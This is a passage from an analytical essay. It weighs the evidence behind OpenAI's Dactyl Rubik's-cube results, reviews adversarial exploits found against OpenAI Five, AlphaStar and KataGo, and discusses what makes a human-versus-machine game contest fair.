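| ADR, two weeks | Sensors in cube | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR, months | Sensors in cube | 17.8 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| ADR, months (best policy) | Sensors in cube | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| The same best policy | Cameras | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

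Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The exact 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with a result, is 26% to 88% for six successes in ten, 3% to 56% for two, and 0% to 31% for none. These intervals also apply to only one sequence of moves. *Timeline & Review of OpenAI's Robotic Hand Project* (2019), published by the computer hardware seller Exxact, reasonably complains that the researchers should have tried many different sequences over many more attempts.

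The 60% figure is especially sensitive to where the halfway mark was set. The ten attempts with the best policy ended after 5, 13, 19, 21, 22, 22, 24, 42, 50 and 50 steps, so two of them only just reached the mark of 22. The rate would have been 80% with a mark of 19 steps and 30% with a mark of 25. The full-scramble rate would have been higher if one attempt had not ended one quarter turn short.

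### How small errors add up

Across its ten attempts, the best policy completed 268 steps. Eight attempts ended with a failed step and the other two reached the 50-step limit, so the policy succeeded on 268 of 276 steps, or 97.1%. The chance of a full solve is lower because the hand must succeed at every step. If each step has the same chance p of success, the chance of completing n steps in a row is pⁿ.

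| Source of face angles | Success per step | 22 steps: predicted | 22 steps: observed | 43 steps: predicted | 43 steps: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors in cube | 97.1% | 52% | 60% | 28% | 20% |
| Cameras | 92.8% | 19% | 20% | 4% | 0% |

This simple model fits the results well. In this model, halving the best policy's error rate per step from 2.9% to 1.45% would raise its chance of completing a full scramble from 28% to 53%. To succeed nine times in ten, the hand would need to fail on only about one step in 400, whereas it failed on about one in 35.

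Even the error rate per step is uncertain, because it is estimated from only eight failures. The 95% interval for success on a single step runs from 94.4% to 98.7%, which implies a success rate of about 8% to nearly 60% on a full scramble.

The steps were probably not equally risky, either. Akkaya and colleagues observed that the hand was more likely to drop the cube early on, before the hand had adapted to it, or after getting stuck on one turn for a while. With the cameras estimating the face angles, half the attempts ended after three or four steps. But with the sensors, five of the eight failures came between the 20th and 25th steps. This may be chance, or those steps may have been awkward for the hand.

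The blog post gives Dactyl's success rate as 60% in general and 20% for a "maximally difficult" scramble, but the 26-turn sequence used to measure the 20% rate came from an ordinary random scramble. It was maximally difficult only in the sense that the hand had to make as many turns as the worst arrangement requires. Only about three of the cube's 43 quintillion arrangements need 26 quarter turns, and the test almost certainly didn't produce one of them.

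The 60% rate, however, applies to very few scrambled cubes. There are 12 quarter turns, two for each face, and so about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ sequences of up to 15 turns. Even if every sequence led to a different arrangement, fewer than one arrangement in 2,500 could be solved in 15 turns or fewer. By the same reasoning, at least 94% of arrangements need 18 turns or more. With flips in the same proportion as in the test, 18 turns would take about 30 steps, and the best policy would have about a 41% chance of completing them. Its success rate on typical scrambles was therefore probably around 30 or 40%, even if the solver always found the shortest solution.

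After a failed attempt, Dactyl could continue if somebody put the dropped cube back in its hand, according to the blog post. Exxact adds that people who solve cubes one-handed in competitions often steady them against a table. Dactyl could not pick up the cube itself, an ability that would let a robot recover from many of its errors.

### Gloves, tied fingers and a toy giraffe

OpenAI also tested the hand in conditions it had not trained for. The researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered it and the cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. Akkaya and colleagues report that the hand could still perform "multiple" rotations and flips in every case, but they did not measure how often it succeeded. Their blog post makes the stronger claim that the hand could perform "most" flips and rotations, though not at its best.

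These demonstrations are decent evidence that the policy had learned more than a fixed routine, since a rubber glove changes the friction and shape of the fingers. They don't show how much the disturbances hurt its performance. According to Exxact, the glove left the fingertips uncovered, so the motion-capture system could still track them.

The researchers measured adaptation more carefully in simulation, where they could run 10,000 trials. The policy took about 5.6 seconds for its first flip and about 4 seconds for later ones. When they erased its memory or changed the simulated physics partway through a trial, it slowed down and then recovered. When they disabled a random joint, it failed much more often at first and then gradually improved, though it never did as well as with a working hand.

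The policy's memory stored information about the cube. The researchers trained a separate network to predict from that memory whether the simulated cube was larger or smaller than average. At the start of a run, its predictions were little better than guesses, but they were soon right more than 80% of the time. Its predictions of the cube's mass were right only 50 to 60% of the time, perhaps because mass matters less when the hand turns the cube slowly and carefully.

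Despite this ability to adjust, the method was still sensitive to changes in the hardware. When the researchers ran their 2018 block policy again on the modified hand, its average fell from 18.8 successes in a row to 4.0. That policy had trained with the narrower, hand-chosen variations, so the drop is also an argument for ADR.

### Marcus's objections

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, called the blog post misleading four days after it appeared. He published a list comparing what he thought OpenAI had said and implied with what it had done. *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* (Wiltz, 2019) summarises his objections and some of OpenAI's replies.

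Marcus's main objection was that the hand had not worked out how to solve the cube. He was right, and OpenAI disclosed this in both the paper and the blog post. Its video was less clear. Irpan quotes the narrator as saying, "We don't tell it how the hand needs to move the cube", with no mention of a solver. This is true of the finger movements, but a viewer could easily think it refers to the moves that solve the puzzle. Irpan believed that OpenAI had acted in good faith but oversimplified.

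He did not think that the solver made the achievement less impressive. Other researchers had trained a network to find solutions to the cube in 2018, and using such a network here would not have made the hand's job harder. Exxact thought the criticism "not very interesting" because the paper and blog post both mention the solver prominently. It also noted that three of Marcus's seven points were versions of this criticism.

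The objection to the sensors is stronger. The paper explains them fully and reports separate results for the cameras. The blog post lists the Giiker cube among several "prototypes", which it describes as stepping stones towards a regular cube, but never mentions that the 60% and 20% rates depended on it. Without the sensors, the rates were 20% and zero. Irpan accepted the solver but objected to this, as he had assumed from the blog post that cameras alone were tracking the cube.

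Wojciech Zaremba, OpenAI's head of robotics, acknowledged that the results without sensors were weaker and said that the vision system should be improvable. But when Marcus claimed that the success rate without sensors was zero on the full task, Zaremba answered, "Not true Gary." The published results support Marcus, since the hand failed all ten times and never got past 31 of the 43 steps. Zaremba may have meant the shorter task, or a success outside those ten attempts, but Wiltz reports no explanation. (Ten failures don't prove that success was impossible, and the camera system's 92.8% reliability per step suggests that it might have managed a full scramble about once in 25 attempts.)

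Marcus also objected to OpenAI's modifications to the hand. The company had added rubber to the fingertips, moved the tracking lights inside the fingers and strengthened the tendons. These changes improved the hand's grip and made it break less often, but did not turn it into a specialised cube-solving machine. The paper describes them in detail, while the blog post mostly stresses that the hand was an existing model.

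OpenAI disclosed the low success rate in its blog post, which gives both percentages in the introduction and later explains what counted as a failure. But the post doesn't mention that the percentages came from only ten attempts, and calling the scramble behind the 20% rate "maximally difficult" made the hand's ordinary performance sound better than it was.

Another complaint was that the skill had not carried over to other objects, although OpenAI presented the project as a step towards general-purpose robots. *Cube Controversy*, a short article on the dispute, likewise observes that the robot could only manipulate the puzzle. OpenAI had used much the same method to turn blocks and prisms in 2018, so the method had worked on more than one object. But each policy in the 2019 paper learned only one task, and the cube required its own simulator, sensors and months of training.

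Marcus called the work impressive but suggested changing the title to "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning". OpenAI's wording was defensible as a description of the whole system, which could take a scrambled cube and return it solved, but less so as a description of the neural networks. *I spent $1 billion and all I got was a Rubik's cube* (Boykis, 2019) quotes OpenAI's announcement on Twitter that it had "trained an AI system to solve the Rubik's Cube", which could also be misread as a claim about the neural networks.

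People did make that mistake. The Next Web cites a Washington Post headline saying the hand had learned to solve the cube "on its Own – Just Like A Human". Even Wiltz, in an article about this dispute, wrote that OpenAI had taught an AI "the rules and methods of solving a cube". OpenAI wasn't responsible for every bad headline, but Marcus's title would have made the Post's much less likely.

### OpenAI's reply and the harder problem

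Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, said he was "surprised and saddened by all the bad faith criticism". Marcus replied that his points were facts and that he had been criticising hype for 30 years. The most popular comment in a Reddit discussion called Marcus's summary "much more misleading than the blog post". Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, found the research interesting but disliked OpenAI's use of "weapons-grade press releases" to spread it.

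OpenAI's best defence was that manipulation had been the goal all along. Computers had long been able to find the moves that solve a cube. In a footnote to the blog post, OpenAI explained that the team chose to work on perception and dexterity because these were still difficult for machines. Dmitry Berenson, a roboticist at the University of Michigan who was not an author of the paper, told MIT Technology Review that turning the parts of a cube is "much harder" than turning the whole cube.

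A machine built specially to solve Rubik's cubes had solved one in 0.38 seconds, whereas Dactyl, at its average speeds, would have needed about seven minutes for the 43 steps. But that machine can't do anything else, and Dactyl used a human-like hand because such hardware could in principle do many jobs. Dactyl's result was valuable because it showed that a policy trained entirely in simulation could control such a hand through dozens of precise movements, even if it seldom finished the sequence.

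This defence answers the objection to the solver, but not the one about the sensors. Seeing an object is part of handling it, and OpenAI itself named perception as one of the two problems it wanted to tackle. Its cameras tracked the position of the whole cube well enough in every test, but could not track its faces well enough to complete a full scramble.

OpenAI stopped its robotics work before fixing this. *Bye Bye Bots* reports that the company closed its robotics programme and disbanded the team, and that Zaremba said a lack of data had held back progress. In 2019, Irpan had wondered whether simulation would eventually be enough for robots or would only prepare them to learn from real experience. He thought it wasteful to ignore real data during training, since even a small amount could reveal things the simulator had left out.

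## Did the agents hold up against opponents who looked for weaknesses?

An agent can beat nearly everyone who meets it for the first time and still lose to anyone who has studied it. Suppose people playing rock-paper-scissors throw scissors 60% of the time, and rock and paper 20% each. An agent that always throws rock wins 60% of its games and loses 20%, while one that throws at random wins only a third. But anyone who notices that the first agent always throws rock can win every game by throwing paper. No strategy does better than break even on average against the random agent.

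*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent's exploitability as how much more the best possible counter-strategy would score against it than a player would score if both sides played perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, if a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, perfect play averages 0. An agent that always throws rock loses every game to paper, so its exploitability is 1, the highest possible. An agent that picks each throw with equal probability has an exploitability of 0.

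An agent can have an exploitable weakness that barely lowers its win rate. If an agent always plays rock and one opponent in a hundred knows to throw paper, the agent's win rate falls only from 60% to 59.4%.

Strategies in StarCraft and Dota also form cycles in which each strategy beats the next, though these cycles are far more complicated. Vinyals and colleagues warn that in such games, training an agent for the highest average win rate may make it easy to exploit. But an opponent usually needs several games against the same agent to find the weakness.

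### Could anyone learn to beat AlphaStar?

TLO and MaNa had no chance to learn one agent's weaknesses over several games, because they played a new agent in every game. Korzekwa adds that DeepMind had rewarded each agent in training for using its own set of units, so what a player learned about one agent might be useless against the next.

Changing agents is a reasonable way to be unpredictable, and human professionals vary their strategies for the same reason. But a professional's habits and weak points carry over from game to game, even when the strategy changes. The ten wins in December 2018 are good evidence that AlphaStar's agents were hard to beat at a first meeting, but not that any one of them would have won a five-game series.

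DeepMind tested AlphaStar on the ladder in 2019 with a single agent for each race at each stage, but the agents played under anonymous accounts. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions "do not directly measure" how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

Players who thought they had met AlphaStar posted their replays, and Korzekwa describes several mistakes that skilled people almost never make. AlphaStar trapped itself inside its own base with its buildings, crowded its army into a dangerous bottleneck to reach one cleverly placed enemy unit, and kept to a strategy that was plainly failing. Lowko, a Dutch player who broadcasts his games, beat an opponent that flew workers into his base to attack his units. He concluded from the replay that the opponent was AlphaStar.

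A person who knew about these habits could probably have exploited some of them, for instance by placing a unit as bait behind a bottleneck in every game. Korzekwa thought the mistakes resembled the one that made AlphaStar lose its game against MaNa, as well as flaws long familiar in computer players. He took them as a sign that the agents did not tend to learn defences against this kind of tactic, but he could not tell whether more training would fix this.

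His evidence is limited because it's unclear who the opponents were, and many of the games probably involved an earlier version of AlphaStar. Nobody showed that the same trick would work repeatedly. Korzekwa also estimated that AlphaStar won most of its games against Grandmasters while making these mistakes, so they can't have been easy for an opponent unfamiliar with AlphaStar to exploit.

### Training agents to find the flaws

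DeepMind had designed AlphaStar's league to find such weaknesses before people did. Twelve agents trained at once, and copies saved during training brought the league to almost 900 players. Only the three main agents, one for each race, were meant to play well against every opponent.

A main agent played 35% of its games against current main agents and 50% against past members of the league, mostly the ones it found hardest. The chance of drawing an opponent was proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is the agent's probability of beating that opponent and a higher p favours the hardest ones more strongly. If p is 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. The remaining 15% of games were against players that the agent had forgotten how to beat and exploiters that had beaten it before.

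Three "main exploiters" looked only for ways to beat the three main agents. When an exploiter was winning more than 70% of its games against all three agents, or had trained for long enough, DeepMind added a copy of it to the league. DeepMind then reset the exploiter to the network that had learned only by imitating people, so that it would look for something new. An exploiter could use a strategy that any other sensible opponent would defeat, as long as the main agents could not. Six "league exploiters" looked in the same way for strategies that no member of the league could handle.

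Vinyals and colleagues tested the exploiters' value with an ablation, in the same simplified setting as their test of speed limits.

| League | Main agents' Elo | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Relative population performance compares whole leagues instead of single agents. Each league fields its agents with the probabilities that make it hardest to exploit, and the score is the expected share of games one league wins against the other. A high-scoring league has agents that can exploit its rival without being too exploitable themselves.

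Adding both kinds of exploiter raised this score about tenfold. The main agents' own strength rose much less, by 284 Elo points. Under the paper's Elo formula, that means they would win about two games in three against main agents trained without exploiters.

Another of the paper's experiments shows even more clearly that an agent can become strong while forgetting how to beat opponents it has already met. An agent trained only against its current self reached an Elo of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 of an agent that also practised against past players. But its win rate against whichever of its own past versions was hardest for it to beat averaged only 46%, compared with 71% for the other agent.

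DeepMind also tested the main agents against 17 strategies that it had kept out of the league. It picked these strategies by hand from human play and trained a separate agent to follow each one. They included early flying units and the "cannon rush", in which a player builds defensive towers beside the enemy's base at the start of the game. Over the 44 days of training, the share of these opponents that the main agents beat in more than half of 160 games rose steadily. The main exploiters did worse against the main agents as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues interpret both trends as signs that the main agents were becoming more robust.

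The first trend is decent evidence that AlphaStar could handle strategies it had not practised against. But the 17 agents followed plans DeepMind had chosen in advance, whereas a person who loses can try something else and repeat whatever works. The exploiters did search for weaknesses, so their decline is more relevant evidence, but it is ambiguous. An exploiter may fail because few weaknesses remain or because its search has got stuck.

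### The Dota 2 Arena

OpenAI had already learned that a run of wins could be misleading. *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that in August 2017, OpenAI's program for one-against-one Dota 2 beat the top professional Arteezy 10–0 and then Sumail, the leading one-against-one player, 6–0. Sumail called it unbeatable. OpenAI then set it up at The International and let people play more than 1,000 games against it, using any trick they liked.

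Opponents found three kinds of trick that worked. One was to get the program's "creeps", the computer-controlled soldiers that march towards the enemy base, to chase a player around the map. With dozens of them out of the way, the program's tower eventually fell. Another was to buy two cheap items that made the player's hero faster than the program's at the start, then get an early kill and build on the lead. The third was to land several hard-to-aim attacks in the first moments of the game, which took a lot of skill.

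OpenAI thought it could fix these problems by adding the missing situations to training, as it had done after a professional won with an unusual choice of items. It also said the five-against-five game would need a system that could handle "totally weird and wacky situations" it had never seen.

OpenAI Five's public test, called Arena, took place in April 2019, after the program beat OG. OpenAI announced beforehand that it wanted to find out how far people could exploit the program or otherwise beat it reliably. Irpan fully expected somebody to find a "cheese" strategy, a strange tactic that works because the opponent isn't prepared for it. OG's captain, N0tail, predicted that his team would win "very very reliably" if it could play 50 games.

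Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 7,215 (99.4%). Twenty-nine teams won the other 42. The first human win came after 459 games, more than six hours into the event, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*.

The 99.4% counts as wins 3,140 games that the human team abandoned. This is reasonable, because people often quit when they were losing, though a few may have left for personal or technical reasons. Leaving these games out hardly changes the result, since OpenAI Five won 4,075 of the other 4,117, or 99.0%. (GamesBeat gives 4,075 as the number of wins.)

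The number of games per team matters more. Teams played OpenAI Five only 2.3 times on average, so in most games its opponents had not already learned its habits. But ONE Esports reports that players discussed the program's weaknesses on Reddit and on chat servers set up for the purpose, so a team could arrive with ideas that others had tested.

One team learned to win repeatedly. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) attributes ten of the 42 human wins to a single team, and ONE Esports says those wins were consecutive. A team with even odds in each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. The other 28 winning teams shared the remaining 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won exactly once.

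The successful team used the same plan each time. Its players spread out across the map's three main paths, attacked buildings and avoided the large group fights at which OpenAI Five excelled. They killed OpenAI Five's creeps before these could reach their base, which protected their buildings because Dota makes a building much harder to damage when the attackers have no creeps nearby. They also used invisibility, which the program handled badly, to damage buildings and escape. Once they had exposed OpenAI Five's ancient, they quickly destroyed it with items bought for attacking buildings, which won the game. ONE Esports says the program did not react enough to defend the ancient.

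The plan was a repeatable tactic that exploited fixed flaws in how OpenAI Five played. The program could not adapt to it because OpenAI had switched off its learning during the event, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*.

Brockman told GamesBeat that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that affect programs written by hand. The results support him if we stress "easy", because the winning plan required five people to coordinate for a whole game. The players who beat OpenAI Five were also mostly very good, and GamesBeat reports that 63% of them held Immortal, Dota's highest rank. OpenAI Five did much better than its one-against-one predecessor, and OpenAI deserves credit for running a test as serious as the Arena.

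But the event was too short to show that the program was hard to exploit. It lasted a little over three days, so other teams had little time to copy and practise the plan. Brockman called the hand-written parts of OpenAI Five a "clear weakness" that more training would not remove, though he thought the program could learn to deal with invisibility. We don't know whether N0tail was right, because OG never played its 50 games, but his prediction seems plausible given that one team in the Arena won ten in a row.

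### The blind spot in KataGo

Researchers have studied this problem much more thoroughly in Go, where programs have been far better than any person for years. Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, by training a second program, the adversary, against a fixed copy of it. The adversary could use KataGo's network to get its response to any position, but had no access to the network's internals.

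The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search, meaning it did not look ahead at possible moves. The adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. These wins depended partly on a quirk of the scoring rules used for computer Go, so the researchers stopped KataGo from passing in such positions and trained a new adversary.

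The second adversary exploited a much more serious flaw. It got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

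The adversary was terrible at Go. Amateurs beat it, it beat KataGo, and KataGo would beat any amateur who played normally. Some researchers had expected cycles like this to become rare among very strong players of games such as Go.

People could use the attack too. One member of the team, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people used the same kind of attack against several other leading Go programs.

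KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo searched very little. After more training against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47% of 400 games with a modified ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) went on to attack later versions of KataGo and tried stronger defences. The table gives the results of attacks trained against each version.

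| Version of KataGo | Positions examined per move | Attack | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before any defence against rings | 4,096 | Ring | 97% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | Modified ring | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | Modified ring | 65% |
| December 2023, more such training | 512 | "Gift" | 91% |
| May 2024, trained on the newer attacks too | 65,536 | Larger ring | 56% |
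| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | New ring | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | Ring from the ninth round | 42% |

The "gift" attack, which did not involve rings, induced KataGo to give away two stones as if it could then capture one back, although a rule against repeating earlier positions made the recapture illegal. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network received an input marking the moves the rule forbade.

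In the nine-round defence, the researchers alternately trained an adversary to beat KataGo and KataGo to beat the adversary. The final version of KataGo beat nearly every attack it had practised against. The researchers then trained a new adversary with less than 5% of the computation the defended program had needed, and this produced the 81% in the table. To a person, the various rings look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo learned to deal with particular rings without learning the general idea.

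Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer to see whether the original network's design had caused the problem. The new program still lost to ring attacks. The researchers suspect self-play is the cause, because an agent that plays only against itself may never have a reason to explore positions that both sides misjudge.

### What Go implies for AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

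The Go results show that an agent can be far better than any human on average and still lose to a simple plan that an amateur could spot. AlphaStar's high rank on the StarCraft ladder and OpenAI Five's win over the Dota world champions therefore don't rule out a similar weakness.

They also show that a blind spot can stay hidden for years. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before them. Most of those users were practising or analysing games, whereas the Arena's players were trying to break OpenAI Five. But the Arena lasted only three days, compared with KataGo's three years of public use.

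KataGo's flaw doesn't show that AlphaStar or OpenAI Five had one as bad. The attackers in Go had a copy of the program and could train against it for as long as they could pay for the computation. People playing AlphaStar or OpenAI Five had no such access. (OpenAI's later agent, Rerun, nearly always beat OpenAI Five, but it was a better player overall, so its wins weren't attacks in Wang and colleagues' sense.) However, KataGo was partly protected by searching ahead before each move, which the two video-game programs didn't do. The attackers won less often when it searched more.

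In theory, AlphaStar's exploiters make it better defended than OpenAI Five. OpenAI Five trained only against itself and its older versions, and Tseng and colleagues blame a similar arrangement for KataGo's flaw. Wang and colleagues suggest that a league like AlphaStar's might be more robust than ordinary self-play, though it needs more computation.

The nine-round defence comes closest to testing that suggestion, and it gives a reason for caution. In three of the rounds, the adversary did relatively badly, which made KataGo look safer than it was. The final adversary later beat all those versions of KataGo, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck. The same thing could have happened to AlphaStar's main exploiters when their results declined. DeepMind could have checked by freezing the final agents and training new exploiters against them, but Vinyals and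 colleagues report no such experiment.

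## What makes a contest between a person and a machine a fair test?

DeepMind changed the conditions AlphaStar played under between December 2018 and October 2019. In their *Nature* paper, Vinyals and colleagues write that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness in real-time human-computer matches". They wanted some limits because Blizzard had designed StarCraft for people, who can only act and react so fast, and without those limits on speed it would be a different game.

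*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) starts from ordinary games and sports. People usually call a contest unfair when something that should not affect the game gives one side a large advantage. It would be unfair to let chess players pay for better pieces, but strength is a fair advantage in weightlifting because the sport is meant to test it. To apply this to StarCraft, we have to decide what the game is supposed to test, and people who argued about AlphaStar wanted it to test different things. Most of their arguments rely on one of four standards.

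| Standard | Rule for the machine | What the rule is for |
|---|---|---|
| Same controls | It sees the screen and uses a mouse and keyboard | Testing everything a player does, including seeing and aiming |
| Matched statistics | Its speed, delay and accuracy equal those of human players | Comparing its strength with people's |
| Handicap | It is slower and less accurate than its opponents | Making sure that a win comes from decisions |
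| Training limits | It gets whatever limits make it explore strategy, even if no person could match them | Research on planning |

### One battle under each standard

Suppose a person and a machine each have twelve Stalkers, and the two armies meet in the middle of the map. At the same moment, the person lands a few soldiers beside the machine's workers. During the ten-second battle, ten of the machine's Stalkers come close to dying, and each will survive if the machine uses Blink to move it away in time.

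With the same controls as a person, the machine can't watch the battle and its workers at the same time. But the rule doesn't limit how fast the cursor moves. The cursor can jump from one Stalker to the next and land on the right pixel every time, so the machine may still save all ten. Canaan and colleagues add that a program playing from the screen image can judge whether an enemy is in range much more accurately than a person can. The person has a different advantage, because anybody who sees a coin, a spider and a fire in an unfamiliar game can guess which one to collect.

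This standard also requires researchers to solve computer vision before they can study strategy. When DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go, a human assistant entered the opponent's moves and placed the program's stones on the board. As Canaan and colleagues point out, a camera and a robot arm would hardly have made AlphaGo a better player or the match fairer.

Suppose a person and a machine are both limited to 300 actions per minute (APM), which allows each of them 50 actions in a ten-second battle. If the person spends 20 of those selecting units and moving the camera, and misclicks another five, only 25 are useful. A machine that selects units from a list and never misclicks can give 50 useful orders, twice as many at the same APM.

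The rule could match accuracy and delay too, but a person's accuracy and delay vary. People aim worse when they hurry, and somebody absorbed in the battle might take several seconds to notice the soldiers among the workers. A machine with a fixed delay of 250 milliseconds would react to them as quickly as to anything else. The AI researcher Mike Cook, whom Canaan and colleagues cite, made a similar observation about OpenAI Five's matches of August 2018. OpenAI Five's reaction time was in theory comparable to a person's, but it interrupted spells and combined powerful abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people.

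The handicap would allow the machine only 15 orders during the battle, make it wait half a second before reacting, and add random errors to its aim. The machine couldn't win by saving Stalkers one at a time, because the person can do that better. It would have to find another way, such as retreating to a narrow path where only a few enemies can shoot at once. If it still won most of its games, better decisions would be the most likely reason. The limits only need to be safely below human level, so the test doesn't require knowing exactly how fast people are.

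We learn much less when a handicapped machine loses than when it wins, because the handicap may have caused the loss. The limits also have to cover every physical advantage the machine has. In StarCraft, a slowed machine that can watch the whole map would still see a raid on its workers sooner than a person would.

Halving AlphaStar's speed limit hardly weakened it against other agents, so a handicap might not have weakened it much against people. But DeepMind reported no games in which a deliberately slow agent played a person.

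Training limits cannot be judged by a single battle, because they are meant to shape what the agent learns over millions of games. An agent that can save all ten Stalkers will learn to keep seeking out this battle. DeepMind's David Choi (2020), in a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo on AlphaStar's interface, describes how much harder it is to discover other strategies. To attack with Banshees, aircraft that can turn invisible, a player has to find out whether the opponent can defend against them, construct several buildings, research the invisibility and then time each attack and retreat. A player who skips any step would have done better not to try. An agent that already wins with Stalkers therefore has little incentive to go through the many failed attempts needed to learn this strategy.

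Researchers also use training limits when no person is involved. Canaan and colleagues mention "sticky actions", which sometimes make an agent in an old Atari game repeat its previous action. These were originally meant to stop agents from winning with a memorised sequence of moves, without looking at the game, but they also prevent inhumanly fast reactions.

By this standard, DeepMind chose its October 2019 limits well, since agents allowed twice as many actions, or unlimited actions, turned out weaker. But in another game the best limit for learning might be far above human speed, and a win against a person under that limit would not be good evidence of better decisions.

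### Fairness as a guide to the right problem

Choi, who was more involved in AlphaStar's interface than in any other part of the project, calls fairness "an important proxy for researching the correct problems". He uses chess to show how unfair conditions can change the problem. If a program has unlimited time, chess becomes a much simpler problem of brute-force search. If it has a microsecond for each game, the problem becomes writing efficient code, and the program has almost no time to plan. Neither version is the game that made chess interesting to researchers, even though the pieces move in the same way.

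StarCraft is interesting partly because players have to divide their attention between planning, scouting, dealing with surprises and carrying out their plans. Giving a machine human limits is therefore a good first guess at how to make it face the same choices. Vinyals and colleagues make a similar argument for their rules. The camera forces AlphaStar to choose where to look, and the cap on actions forces it to decide which actions matter most.

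Human limits are a poor guide to what makes a test fair when they have nothing to do with the problem being studied. A human StarCraft player has to read a unit's health from the screen, but DeepMind wanted to study planning, so it lost little by giving AlphaStar that number directly. The sensors inside OpenAI's Rubik's cube mattered more, because perception was part of what OpenAI had set out to study.

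Choi found that researchers had seldom studied this question for its own sake. Most earlier discussions were short passages in papers written to show that a particular agent was fair, and they tended to focus on reaction times.

### Speed as a skill

StarCraft professionals train for years to become fast, and people don't usually call it unfair when the faster player wins. Canaan and colleagues observe that we praise a person for knowing more, calculating further ahead or staying calm, but may call the same advantages unfair in a machine. A commenter on Korzekwa's essay wondered whether professionals, too, mostly rely on learned reflexes and seldom invent a strategy mid-game.

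These are good reasons to count quick decisions as part of StarCraft. However, a cap on actions limits only how many orders a machine can carry out, not how fast it can decide which 22 to give. Tournament organisers make a similar distinction when a human player's speed comes from equipment rather than skill. Canaan and colleagues cite an article in the technology magazine Motherboard, which points out that players have been disqualified for using a mouse programmed to perform a series of actions.

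The size of the advantage also matters. One professional may be faster than another, but rarely by enough to make the slower player's strategies useless. Vinyals and colleagues say that the superhuman abilities of earlier StarCraft programs did "invalidate certain strategies". Anyone who thinks StarCraft is mainly a contest of speed can accept a win that depends on superhuman speed as fair, but can't also use it as evidence of good planning.

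In another comment on Korzekwa's essay, a reader pointed out that an experienced player doesn't need long-term planning to beat a complete beginner either. That's true, and nobody would judge the experienced player's planning by that game.

### Whether any rule can match a person

If DeepMind caps an agent's speed, critics can object to its accuracy. If it adds errors to the agent's aim, they can object to the data feed. If it replaces the feed with an image of the screen, they can object that human eyes have a blind spot and poor peripheral vision.

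Besides what each side sees and how it acts, Canaan and colleagues compare experience, knowledge, computing power, emotions and common sense. OpenAI Five had practised Dota for far longer than any person could, and it never got tired or nervous. Researchers could imitate nerves by adding random errors at tense moments, but this would defeat the purpose of building the best possible player. Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would require a machine "essentially equivalent to a flesh and blood human". They also argue that winning at a single game cannot establish human-level intelligence.

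Canaan and colleagues are right that complete fairness is out of reach, but some tests are much fairer than others. They treat every kind of fairness as a matter of degree and reject the conclusion that unequal contests have no value. They note that after a famous win, researchers often build systems that need less human expertise, less practice or less extreme reaction speeds.

A difference between the person and the machine matters only if it could have changed the claimed result, so we can also ignore many objections. A robot arm would not have changed AlphaGo's result, but a camera could have changed AlphaStar's. AlphaStar's enormous experience doesn't count against the claim that it reached Grandmaster level, though it would count strongly against a claim that it learned as quickly as a person. A handicap avoids much of the argument because nobody has to measure people exactly.

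### Why slow a machine down?

People use machines partly for their speed. Canaan and colleagues agree that rapid action, and access to more information than a person could process, may be extremely desirable outside games. They cite Haomiao Huang, who thought it was good that AlphaStar had found a strategy that made the most of its advantages, because the research was meant to help solve real problems. A test that limits a system's speed doesn't fully show what the system could do in practice.

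Someone deciding whether to use a system for a job should test it at full speed, with the information and equipment it would have in use. A full-speed StarCraft match is a poor substitute for that test, because AlphaStar's speed depended on its data feed, and a machine in a warehouse or on a road may have no similar feed. Cost matters too. Canaan and colleagues point out that a "superhuman" system is of little practical use in a job if it costs several times as much as the person it would replace.

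None of this makes speed evidence of strategy. It is reasonable to hold a match on unequal terms and describe it accurately.

### The same dispute over ARC-AGI-3

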